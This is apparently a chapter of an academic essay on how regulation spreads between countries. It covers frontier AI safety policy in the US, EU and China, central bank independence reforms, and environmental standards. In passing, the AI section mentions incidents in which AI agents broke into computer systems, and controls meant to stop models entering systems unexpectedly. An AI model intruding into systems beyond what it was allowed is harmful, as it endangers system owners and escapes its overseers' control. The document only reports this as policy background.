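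The administration became more interested in safety in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In June Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the administration cut it after the industry objected. Officials settled the details with developers in August but kept the resulting framework private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so other countries can't copy it.

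In June the US government also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Center for American Progress says this forced the company to remove them from public access. Washington therefore objects more to general duties than to government control itself.

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a White House Accord on AI safety. It commits them to technical controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. The original text had no dates, but the companies and the White House agreed on some on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

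| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check how safely its models behave |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check that it is keeping its promises |

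The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the audit itself has no deadline.

The Accord's content brings American policy closer to the EU's Code, which normally requires independent evaluators, and to the Illinois law, but its legal force is very different. When the White House announced the Accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the administration is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

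### American pressure on European law

The United States has openly used trade threats against European digital rules. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden American technology companies. That August he threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that kept such rules. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States.

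The EU kept enforcing its laws. In September 2025, less than two weeks after the August threat, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its power in online advertising. In December it fined the social network X €120 million under the platform law.

The AI Act had critics inside Europe too. In mid-2025 Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, and CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, thought the most likely outcome was a delay of 12 to 24 months for both the frontier duties and the high-risk rules. The EU kept the August 2025 deadline for the frontier duties, as the head of the AI Office had insisted it would, and later delayed only the high-risk rules.

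Drezner's theory can explain this resistance, because the EU's market is large enough to make it a great power too. But threats can work without changing a law. A regulator that fears tariffs might open fewer investigations or accept a weak safety report, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. The Commission's power to fine frontier developers is still too new for anyone to tell whether this is happening.

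### China's rules stay mostly at home

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public there to follow binding rules on content, training data and personal information. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Jernite, Chen and colleagues note in *China's AI Policies* that local rules are invalid if they contradict national ones, so China's national government has no equivalent of the US federal government's fight with California.

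These rules deal mainly with political content and consumer protection, and much less with biological weapons or loss of control. That may be changing. In November 2026 China committed to faster AI legislation and to safety standards that cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, though it is unclear how strict those standards will be.

There is little evidence that other governments copy China's AI rules. In 2021, the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz described a "Beijing effect", but it works largely through technology. Governments that buy Chinese networks and data centres may take on Chinese technical standards without passing a Chinese-style law.

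AI models could have a similar effect. Jernite and colleagues count twelve Chinese organisations that had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026, compared with six American ones. All twelve had released at least one such model for anyone to download. If a company in Brazil uses one, its product may behave in ways shaped by Chinese content rules, but downloading the model doesn't oblige the company to register its service in China. These releases also limit what the United States and the EU could achieve by agreeing on rules without China.

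Lawfare disputes a common belief in Washington that China can't or won't regulate its AI industry. Whether or not the belief is true, American politicians who hold it have little reason to seek an agreement that they expect China to ignore.

### Leicht's advice to everyone else

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) that countries without a frontier AI developer can't control AI development in the United States or China and should stop trying.

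He accepts that a law on market access can change how companies build their models, which is how the Brussels effect is supposed to work. He also calls the safety chapter of the EU's Code an effective tool. But he doubts that the EU would enforce a duty that became a real burden, because he expects developers to ask the US administration for help and the EU to give way. He thinks such laws worked best when officials could build them up quietly, before presidents and voters took an interest, and that AI is now too prominent for that.

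Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm, because it lets opponents in the United States dismiss safety rules as a European import and uses up smaller countries' scarce bargaining power on a global benefit. He would rather those countries prepared for the misuse of AI and for its effects on their economies. Koonin makes the related argument that a single government, whatever the size of its country, can regulate how people use AI but can't decide which AI abilities exist in the world.

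Schwab and colleagues reply that the published record is too thin to settle the question, because most surveys count AI laws without recording what they require or of whom. Their own survey of 20 jurisdictions partly supports Leicht. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. But this shows only that governments haven't tried, not that they would fail.

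Leicht himself offers some of the best replies to this view. He concedes in *The Awareness Gap* that if many countries regulated AI in ways that cut developers' revenue, investors would have less reason to fund ambitious models. He adds that the Netherlands could restrict exports of ASML's machines, which chipmakers need to make advanced chips. Both options would require countries to accept economic losses, and the first works only if many of them act together. In an interview with Reed, Leicht proposes that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. They could then regulate those models' developers directly, though the project would be exposed to American pressure.

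Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more modestly that these countries can't match the two leaders but need enough capacity to choose between them. A country that can switch suppliers has some power to set conditions. Oladimeji, writing on a discussion forum, objects that Leicht's advice suits places like Canada and the EU, which have the institutions to carry out a national strategy, but that many poorer countries lack such institutions.

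The EU's frontier duties have survived so far, which counts against one part of Leicht's forecast. But he predicted that the EU would retreat when a duty became costly to a developer, and a large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a much harder test.

### What power leaves unexplained

The power of major governments explains the lack of a global agreement well. Leicht points out that the United Nations can do little on an issue if a major power objects, and the United States has refused to accept foreign limits on its AI companies. Better evidence about AI risks wouldn't remove that obstacle unless it changed what the US government wanted.

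The US government's preferences on AI safety changed between January 2025, when the administration revoked its predecessor's AI safety order, and September 2026, by which time it was asking companies to hire auditors. The American market hadn't shrunk in the meantime, and China hadn't forced the change. The more likely causes were Mythos and a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. Simmons openly takes the dominant centre's own rules as given, and Drezner mostly does the same with the great powers' interests. We can use their theories to predict how far a decision in Washington will reach, but we need an account of learning or domestic politics to explain the decision.

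The state laws also don't fit Drezner's picture of the United States as a single actor. California, New York and Illinois kept or passed strict rules that the federal government opposed. Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so these three states could end up setting the rules for the whole country. That does fit Drezner's point about large markets.

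Australia may provide a clearer test, because it has neither a great power's market nor a frontier developer. If it enacts its six planned duties in 2027 and American companies comply despite objections from Washington, that will count against the view Drezner and Leicht share. If it drops the duties after a threat of tariffs, their view will look much stronger.

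## Central bank independence as a test of whether copied laws change practice

Frontier AI laws are too few and too new for anyone to tell which of these views is right. Central bank laws offer a better test, because more than fifty countries rewrote theirs in one decade, and researchers have had time to examine why they did so and whether their central banks behaved differently afterwards.

A central bank sets interest rates, and it is independent if the government can't tell it where to set them. Governments have a reason to want that power, since low interest rates create jobs for a while, which helps before an election. But workers and companies learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Economists call this the time-inconsistency problem, because a government that sincerely promises low inflation will later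 have a reason to break its promise. Fernández-Albertos (2015) explains the usual remedy in *The Politics of Central Bank Independence*. The government gives control of interest rates to officials who dislike inflation more than it does and whom it can't overrule, so people have more reason to believe the promise.

### The wave of the 1990s

The sociologists Simone Polillo and Mauro Guillén counted eight countries that changed their central bank statutes between the early 1970s and 1989. More than fifty did so in the 1990s, and only one country reduced its central bank's independence in that decade. According to Fernández-Albertos, the average score for legal independence rose by about two standard deviations between the 1980s and the 2000s.

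Part of this wave was harmonisation, since EU countries had to make their central banks independent before they could adopt the euro. In *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, Romelli (2022) finds that reforms peaked in 1998, the year the European Central Bank opened. Former communist countries also wrote new central bank laws in the 1990s, when they had all just begun to build market economies. Like the two countries in the blackout example, they might have passed similar laws without influencing one another.

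Countries outside these two groups were also part of the wave. New Zealand reformed its central bank in 1989, and several Latin American countries wrote independence into their constitutions around the same time.

### Trade, loans and the choices of other countries

In *Globalization Pressures and the State* (2005), Polillo and Guillén followed 71 countries from 1990 to 2000. They scored each country's central bank law on a standard index of legal independence and looked for what predicted a higher score. Three of the possible predictors measured a country's own exposure to the world economy through trade, foreign investment and IMF lending.

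They also used two spatial lags, the weighted averages of other countries' policies described earlier. One gave the most weight to a country's main trading partners, and the other to its trade rivals, meaning countries with a similar pattern of trade. For example, if Mexico and Thailand both sell mainly to the United States, American law counts heavily in Mexico's first measure and Thai law in its second.

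All five measures went with greater legal independence, but each result has more than one possible explanation.

| Legal independence was greater in countries where... | Mechanism that fits best | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| trade was larger | Regulatory competition | Governments that favour open markets may also favour independent central banks |
| foreign investment was larger | Regulatory competition | Investors may prefer countries that were going to reform anyway |
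| IMF lending was larger | Coercion | Countries borrow from the IMF in a crisis, which may itself prompt reform |
| trading partners had independent central banks | Emulation | Officials may learn from the partners they deal with most |
| trade rivals had independent central banks | Regulatory competition | Rivals often have similar economies and similar problems |

The result for trade rivals, like the earlier one for investment treaties, is hard to explain as governments following a general fashion. It suggests that they worried about losing something to the countries that reformed first.

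### Independence as a signal to investors

They probably stood to lose money from abroad. The political scientist Sylvia Maxfield argued in 1997 that governments make their central banks independent to convince foreign investors that they will manage the economy responsibly. Inflation reduces the value of what a government repays in its own currency, so lenders charge higher interest if they expect it.

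Suppose a country owes €100 billion, and having an independent central bank would lower the interest rate it pays by half a percentage point. The country would save €500 million a year once it had refinanced all its debt. If its rivals reform first, lending to them becomes less risky, and the country may have to offer higher interest to keep its investors. Competition then pushes governments towards a stricter rule, the opposite of a race to the bottom.

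Bodea and Hicks (2015), in *International finance and central bank independence*, tested this explanation with data on when each country changed its law. According to Romelli, their dataset covers 108 reforms in 83 countries between 1972 and 2010, and they found that competition for international capital made reform more likely. Their work is also part of the evidence that independence is associated with better credit ratings and larger inflows of capital.

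Some countries had much more to gain from reform than others. Garriga (2010) finds in *Determinants of Central Bank Independence in Developing Countries* that developing countries in need of capital made their central banks more independent, while the same need had the opposite effect in developed countries. One possible reason is that a rich country with a long record of repaying its debts has less need to reassure lenders. *Why Do Politicians Implement Central Bank Independence Reforms?*, by Daunfeldt, Hellström and Landström, counts reforms in 81 of 119 countries and finds that reform was more likely when foreign debt was relatively high.

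A new statute also does little to help a government if investors doubt it will be followed. Fernández-Albertos describes an argument by the political scientist Lawrence Broz that central bank independence is convincing only where politics is open enough for outsiders to notice interference. A secretive government may do better by fixing its exchange rate, because anyone can check whether it has kept that promise.

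Bodea and Higashijima similarly argue, in *Central Bank Independence and Fiscal Policy*, that legal independence restrains deficits mainly in countries with the rule of law, a free press and limits on executive power. A dictator could copy the statute word for word and still force the central bank to finance government spending.

### What the IMF asked for

The IMF could also demand reform directly. *The role of IMF conditionality for central bank independence* (Kern, Reinsberg and Rau-Goehring, 2020) shows that IMF loans carried hardly any conditions about independence in the late 1970s but almost 30 in the mid-1990s. The IMF pays most of its loans to central banks, and it added these conditions to stop governments from getting at the money. It also hoped to reassure investors and gain an ally inside the country. In Romania, for example, the central bank supported spending cuts that the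 IMF wanted and the government found painful.

The IMF also defended central bank independence in countries that had already adopted it. In 2011 it threatened to withdraw from a loan agreement with Hungary if the government passed a law that weakened the central bank. When Argentina asked for $50 billion in 2018, with inflation above 25 per cent, the head of the IMF welcomed the government's commitment to its central bank's independence.

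Kern and colleagues compared IMF programmes with and without such conditions, using data on up to 124 countries. The conditions raised a country's score by about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The IMF doesn't choose countries at random, and the researchers used statistical methods to correct for this, though such methods never remove the problem completely.

That is a modest effect for a lender dealing with governments desperate for money. It was larger in small open economies, during financial crises, and in countries where many political actors could block a reform. In those last countries, the government may have already wanted the reform and used the IMF's demand to overcome its opponents, in which case the IMF hardly coerced the government.

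### What came before reforms and reversals

Romelli assembled a longer record, covering 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. He found 2,490 changes to central bank laws, but only 286 changed the bank's independence. To identify those, he answered 42 questions about each law, such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank may lend to the government. He combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1 and recalculated it after every change in the law.

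His main model estimates how much a country's score changes in a year. In simplified form:

change in score = a·L + b·(R − L) + c·I + d·U + e·P + other conditions

*L* is the country's own score and *R* is the average score of the other countries in its region. *I* equals 1 if the country has recently had an IMF loan, *U* equals 1 if it is about to join a monetary union, and *P* equals 1 if it has recently had inflation above 20 per cent. Each equals 0 otherwise. The model also includes the country and year terms described earlier.

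| Condition | Estimated effect on the score, in points a year on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Other countries in the region average 20 points more | +0.8 (+1.6 in developing countries alone) |
| IMF loan in the previous two years | +0.4 |
| Joins a monetary union within five years | +4.2 |
| Inflation above 20 per cent in the previous two years | +0.5 |

Most of these numbers are small because they are averages over many years in which countries changed nothing. The effect of joining a monetary union is about ten times that of an IMF loan, and it comes mainly from countries that joined the euro. Those countries had agreed to a specific rule and couldn't join without meeting it. The IMF figure covers all loans, including those without conditions on the central bank, which may be why it is smaller than the estimate by Kern and colleagues.

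The regional effect appears to come from developing countries. It could reflect emulation, since officials may copy respected neighbours, or competition, since neighbours often want money from the same investors, and Romelli's model can't separate the two.

Reforms that weakened independence followed different conditions. Financial crises made them more likely, and they typically came after the election of nationalist parties. IMF loans did not predict them.

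The result for financial crises partly reflects how the index works. A central bank gets a lower score if it supervises commercial banks, and many governments gave central banks that job after the 2008 crisis. A government may do this without wanting any say over interest rates. But governments also took a larger share of central banks' profits after financial crises, which does reduce their financial independence. *Central bank independence in Latin America* (2022) describes how governments there took back delegated powers to different degrees as central banking became more political.

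### Were governments learning?

Governments had a famous success to learn from in West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which kept inflation low for decades while the economy grew. Its example shaped the design of the European Central Bank.

Meseguer (2006), in *Learning and economic policy choices*, tested whether governments changed their policies as rational learners would, by updating their beliefs as results came in. Learning helped explain why governments liberalised trade, privatised companies and signed agreements with the IMF. It did not explain why they made their central banks independent, and neither did imitation or outside pressure.

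Her result on outside pressure conflicts with the later studies of IMF loans. Those studies deserve more weight here because they used better records of when laws changed and, in one case, of what the IMF had asked for. Her result on learning is easier to accept, because the evidence available to governments was hard to interpret. Early studies found lower inflation in countries with independent central banks, but the economist Adam Posen pointed out that a public that hates inflation may produce both, even if independence itself has no effect.

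The German example was ambiguous too. Part of Germany's success came from how unions and employers coordinated wages, so a country that copied only the central bank couldn't count on the same results. The Bundesbank was also less free from politics than its admirers believed. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt threatened to change the bank's statute, and Susanne Lohmann found that its independence in practice depended on how many political parties would have had to agree to overrule it.

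A government that reforms after high inflation at home may simply be solving its own problem, so Romelli's finding about high inflation doesn't by itself show learning from abroad. The reform counts as learning from abroad only if results in other countries persuaded the government that independence was the solution.

McNamara (2002) argues in *Rational Fictions* that governments were largely copying a respected model when they made their central banks independent. In her view, the economic case for independence was weaker than its supporters claimed, and the reform appealed to governments because it made them look modern and responsible. If adoption was mainly symbolic, governments had little reason to respect that independence once the laws had passed.

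### Governments kept the power to choose the governor

Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, tested whether governments stopped interfering after they changed the law. They examined 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. For each appointment, they looked at how the international press described the choice and at the new governor's ties to the government, such as earlier government jobs, shared ideology or friendships. They also asked 587 economists about appointments in their own countries, and 262 replied.

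Ioannidou and colleagues found that appointments of central bank governors became more political after countries passed laws to protect governors from interference, particularly where the central bank had also gained the power to set monetary policy. If the reforms had worked as intended, governments would have appointed fewer allies. Once a government could no longer give the governor orders, it had more reason to appoint someone who would do what it wanted without being told.

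The economists were judging many of these appointments years later, so they may have remembered a governor as political because inflation rose afterwards. But when the researchers separately analysed biographies and press coverage, they also found no sign that appointments had become more independent.

Governments were less likely to respond to central bank reform with political appointments while they were trying to join the EU or had an IMF programme. In both cases, outsiders had a reason to keep watching after the law had passed and a reward they could still withhold.

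Investors also paid attention to appointments, and a government's bond prices tended to rise when it announced a more independent governor. A one-standard-deviation increase in the governor's independence raised bond returns by 0.12 per cent over 11 days. The effect was larger in countries without an inflation target or the euro, where a governor had more freedom to make bad decisions. Competition for capital therefore gave governments a reason to pass the law, but investors could see that the law alone didn't determine how the bank would behave.

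When governors were one standard deviation more independent, inflation was also 0.46 percentage points lower and the chance of a government debt crisis was 4.1 points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that the causation may run the other way, because a government short of money has more reason to appoint an ally.

This is evidence that adoption was hollow, but only partly. The laws often remained in force, and a friendly governor still had more freedom than an official under a minister's command. Some governments went further. Turkey's central bank was legally independent, but two successive governors left after disputes with President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan over interest rates, one after 16 months and the next after only four. In Greece, prosecutors brought a case against the governor's wife, which many people saw as an attempt to make him resign. A court eventually acquitted her.

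A law that frees central bankers from ministers doesn't make them neutral either, because it may do nothing to limit the influence of future employers. Fernández-Albertos describes a study by Christopher Adolph of about 600 monetary policymakers in 20 countries over five decades. Those who had worked in finance tended to take a harder line on inflation, partly because they hoped to return to the industry.

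### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Even the United States, whose central bank is much older than the 1990s wave of independence laws, has not settled how much independence to allow it. President Trump repeatedly threatened to fire Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, after it raised interest rates in 2018. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies.

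On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while she challenges her dismissal (Almazora, 2026, *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*). The ruling did not settle how far a president's power to remove governors extends. The court recognised a measure of independence for the Federal Reserve but did not define how much (Rugaber, 2026, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*).

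The court removed that protection from other agencies on the same day. In a case about Rebecca Slaughter, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, it ruled that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies at will, overturning a 91-year-old precedent (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). Federal laws still required the president to have a reason to dismiss these officials, but the court held that this requirement violated the Constitution. The agencies therefore lost independence without Congress amending those laws, and an index that scored only the statutes would have missed the change.

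### Who would reward a country for strict AI safety rules?

Competition helped spread central bank independence because investors rewarded the countries that adopted it, and could do so within days of an announcement. A country that makes AI developers test their models carefully may prevent a catastrophe elsewhere, but foreigners can't reward it for that through the bond market, and investors in AI companies may see the tests as a cost. Insurers and business customers could reward safer developers if they expected to bear some of the losses from an accident. A country or bloc with a large market could make access depend on the quality of other countries' rules, much as the EU required countries that wanted the euro to have independent central banks. The IMF is less likely to apply pressure, because weak AI rules don't directly threaten the repayment of its loans. Anyone offering a reward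 would need to check the statute and also who runs the regulator, whether the government can fire them, and whether they have ever refused to accept a developer's safety report. Otherwise, countries could earn the reward with weak AI laws or with strict ones that they don't enforce.

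## Environmental law as a test of whether competition lowers standards

Foreign investors rewarded countries for making their central banks independent, so competition pushed countries toward stricter central bank laws. Pollution rules are a better test for a race to the bottom, because they raise manufacturers' costs and factories abroad may not have to follow them. Critics of globalisation predicted that open trade would lead governments to relax these rules, or at least stop tightening them, to protect domestic industries.

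If the critics were right, pollution rules should have weakened or stalled as trade grew. Countries that trade heavily with each other should have ended up with similar rules, since each would have to keep its companies' costs in line with the other's. Trade should have had the most effect on rules that make traded goods more expensive, and hardly any on rules such as forest protection. Governments should also have reacted more to rivals with laxer rules than to rivals with stricter ones.

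### Forty policies in 24 countries

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, looked for most of these patterns in 21 European countries, the United States, Japan and Mexico between 1970 and 2000. Experts on each country answered questions about 40 policies, from lead in petrol to soil protection. The researchers recorded whether a country had each policy and, where relevant, which instrument it used (such as a tax or a legal limit) and how strict the limit was.

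The rules did not weaken. The average policy existed in 11 per cent of the countries in 1970 and in 78 per cent by 2000, and limits on pollution generally became stricter.

Holzinger and her co-authors scored, on a scale from 0 to 100, how similar environmental policies were in each of the 276 pairs of countries in their sample. The average score rose from 4 in 1970 to 56 in 2000. But the average for the strictness of limits alone reached only 33, so governments agreed much more on having a rule than on how strict it should be.

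They then estimated which links between two countries were associated with faster convergence. Shared membership of the EU and of treaties with binding rules was the proxy for harmonisation. Membership of organisations where officials meet regularly was the proxy for "transnational communication", which covers both learning and emulation. Trade and economic openness were the proxy for regulatory competition.

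| What the two countries shared | Influence it stands for | Extra convergence over a decade, in points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU membership | Harmonisation | +3.0 | Only just |
| Joining organisations with binding rules | Harmonisation | +4.0 | Yes |
| Belonging to organisations where officials meet | Learning and emulation | +3.6 | Yes |
| Trade with each other | Regulatory competition | +1.1 | No |
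| Open economies | Regulatory competition | +0.4 | No |

Each number except the one for EU membership is for a one-standard-deviation increase. Trade made no clear difference even to rules on products and production, where competition should matter most.

The results for harmonisation and communication are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because many of the same organisations count towards both. Communication helped explain whether two countries had the same policies, but not whether their limits became more alike. Officials who meet abroad seem to copy each other's policies more often than the specific limits those policies set.

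The weak result for competition has several possible explanations besides the obvious one, that competition has little effect. Most countries had few pollution rules in 1970, so they had little to relax. Pressure that held back every country equally would not show up in a comparison of pairs of countries. And governments that feared a race may have agreed on common rules before it could start, as the central bankers in Basel did. Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* supports the last explanation. Using data up to 2005, it found that standards rose and that governments sought international agreement when competition was imminent.

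The United States, the largest economy in the group, had 13 of the 40 policies in 1980, more than most of the other countries, and still had 13 in 1990. By 2000 it had 17, the fewest of all, while Denmark and the Netherlands had 39 each.

### What an importing country can check

A product standard governs a property of what a company sells, such as how much carbon monoxide a car emits. A process standard governs how the company makes it, such as how much sulphur dioxide the factory emits. An importing country can test a car and turn it away if it fails, which world trade rules generally allow, but testing the car doesn't show how much the factory polluted.

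The two kinds of standard also affect competition differently. If Germany limits exhaust fumes, Toyota and Volkswagen both have to meet the limit on every car they sell there. If Germany requires filters on factory chimneys, Volkswagen has to pay for filters at its German plants, while Toyota's plants in Japan don't need them. Volkswagen therefore has more reason to fight the chimney rule than the exhaust limit, and Toyota has no reason to ask for a similar chimney rule in Japan.

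Trade should therefore put upward pressure mainly on product standards. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer accept that the argument for a race to the bottom is more persuasive for process standards.

But in the data that Holzinger and her co-authors collected, process standards spread at least as widely as product standards. By 2000 the average process rule existed in 84 per cent of the countries and the average product rule in 80 per cent. Limits on the heavy metals that factories discharge into rivers, for example, existed in a quarter of the countries in 1970 and in nearly all of them by 2000. No international law required these limits, but countries such as Hungary, which copied Germany's, adopted them anyway, and they became stricter as they spread.

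Foreign buyers can't have caused this, since they couldn't see the rivers. People who live beside a polluted river can vote against the government that allows the pollution, which is probably part of the explanation. Even a process standard that companies dislike can survive if it protects the country's own citizens.

### How exhaust limits spread

Cars are the standard example of Vogel's California effect. California set strict exhaust limits, and once carmakers had developed cleaner engines to keep selling there, they wanted equally strict rules at home.

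In 1970 the US Clean Air Act required 90 per cent cuts in the main exhaust pollutants. The technology to achieve this did not yet exist, and the government postponed the deadline until 1983. Japan, which sold many cars in America, applied similar limits in 1978. European governments were divided by their carmakers' exports. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013) describes how Germany and Britain, both large exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. France, which exported few cars to the United States, vetoed the proposal, so Europe adopted milder limits.

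Germany tried again to get stricter European rules in the 1980s, when its public was worried about acid rain. Its carmakers already built cleaner cars for American customers, so stricter rules would cost them less than they would cost French and Italian carmakers. Campaigners and exporters both wanted the change, like Vogel and Kagan's Baptists and bootleggers, and the European rules became stricter.

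Saikawa then asked whether the same pressure explains adoption in poorer countries. Only the United States and Japan had adopted strict limits by 1976. By 2009, 67 countries had them, including 36 developing countries, and none had repealed them. She used an event-history model of 129 countries from 1980 to 2000 to separate pressure from customers from pressure from rival exporters. Customer pressure arises when the countries that buy a country's cars adopt the limits. Pressure from rival exporters should be strongest for countries with few export markets and a small share of each.

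Both kinds of pressure were associated with adoption. A country that sent all its car exports to countries with strict limits had about six times the odds of adopting them in a given year as a similar country that sent none there. Foreign aid made no clear difference, which is evidence against coercion as a cause. Countries were also more likely to adopt the limits if they belonged to more environmental organisations or if more countries already had them, so learning and emulation probably also helped. Some of the spread was harmonisation, because EU members had to have the limits by 1999.

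Perkins and Neumayer tested the idea with a finer measure, grading the exhaust rules of up to 147 developing countries from 0 to 4 by which version of the European standard they matched. A one-standard-deviation increase in car exports to strict markets raised the odds of a country being one grade stricter by 90 per cent. The link held when they followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008, which rules out many lasting differences between countries as an explanation. Countries with more foreign investment in their car industry also had stricter rules in 2008, but that result disappeared in some versions of the model.

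In their comparison of countries in 2008, selling cars to customers in strict countries had a clear effect, but overall trade and investment did not. This may help explain why Holzinger and her co-authors found so little, since they measured all trade between two countries, regardless of the goods or which country was stricter.

China adopted the European limits in 2000, even though most Chinese carmakers sold almost nothing abroad. Managers and officials there told Saikawa in interviews that companies with cleaner technology had lobbied for the limits. Saikawa and Urpelainen, in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, argue that export pressure can't explain such a case. They propose that a developing country with a lot of foreign investment can use strict rules to make foreign companies bring in better technology.

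Carmakers can also spread an improvement without any change in foreign law. From 2009 Japan paid people who bought new cars that beat its fuel-economy target. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026), in *Global Policy Spillovers*, compared models sold in both Japan and the United States with models sold in the United States but not Japan. The subsidy improved the fuel economy of the shared models by 25.2 per cent in Japan and by 8.65 per cent, about a third as much, in the United States. Most of the resulting cut in carbon dioxide happened in the United States, because Americans buy more of these cars and drive them further.

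This is good evidence for the de facto effect that Bradford describes, but it also shows that the effect can be partial. A company can sell different products in two markets and still share part of the design. Ito and his co-authors found that the savings from sharing a design came mainly from cars built in the same place for both markets.

California's influence looks much weaker outside the car market. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what industries in each American state spent on controlling pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor role as a leader. Much of this spending is on making factories cleaner, and a factory in Ohio can sell to Californians without meeting California's rules on chimney emissions.

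### A certificate for what buyers can't see

Buyers can put some pressure on a foreign factory by asking for certification to ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. The standard requires the company to write an environmental policy, set its own objectives, monitor its progress and correct its failures, but it does not limit pollution. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets these requirements.

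Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that companies were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 if it was already common in their country's main export markets. Trade can therefore raise process standards, at least voluntary ones that let companies choose their own targets. The size of the effect is less certain, because Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, found substantial publication bias in this research. Journals have favoured certain results, which may make the link look stronger than it is.

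Certification seems to improve companies' conduct a little, mostly where others can see it. Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared nearly 3,700 facilities in the United States and concluded that certified ones complied with air pollution law better than they would have without the certificate. Their later study of whole countries, *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013), estimates that 10 per cent more certificates are associated with about 0.6 per cent less sulphur dioxide. They found no clear change in water pollution, and had expected a weaker effect there because regulators and campaigners pay more attention to visible pollution.

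A year later, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that certification benefited air quality only in countries with relatively weak environmental laws. Certification may therefore partly make up for missing regulation, but it adds little to strict regulation.

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) also links wider adoption of the standard to lower energy use per unit of output and lower greenhouse gas emissions. EVS (2026), Estonia's standards body, reports preliminary Canadian research on 83 countries in which 1 per cent more certificates were associated with 0.14 per cent lower emissions per unit of national income. Standards bodies stand to benefit from such a result, and a country modernising its factories might gain certificates and cut emissions without one causing the other.

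### Enforcement in the American states

The international evidence on pollution rules is mostly about laws. Holzinger and her co-authors suspected that governments might still be racing to the bottom in enforcement. A government that wants a good reputation abroad can adopt a strict limit, then help its industries by sending few inspectors.

American states are a good place to test whether competition lowers standards, because many of them enforce the same federal laws. If one state fines factories less often than another for the same offence, a difference in the statute can't be the reason. The federal government rarely steps in when a state is lenient.

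Researchers can look for a race by asking how a state responds to the states it competes with for investment. In simplified form:

E = a·D·R + b·(1 − D)·R + other conditions

*E* is how strictly the state enforces the law this year, and *R* is the average strictness among its rivals. *D* equals 1 if the state was stricter than its rivals the year before, and 0 otherwise. If states simply imitate one another, *a* and *b* will both be above zero. In a race to the bottom, only *a* will be above zero, because a strict state relaxes when its rivals do, but a lenient state has no reason to tighten when its rivals become stricter.

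Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how US states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to their rivals, but they seemed to follow one another towards stricter enforcement as well as weaker enforcement. In a race to the bottom, they would respond mainly when rivals weakened enforcement.

*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Woods, examined 35 years of enforcement of federal rules on air pollution and surface mining and found the lopsided pattern that Konisky's earlier study had not. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The newer study covers more than twice as many years, so it deserves more weight on air pollution. It did not examine water or hazardous waste, so it does not overturn the earlier result for those.

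Many US states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to set stricter pollution limits than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. The laws can't lower a state's limits below the federal minimum.

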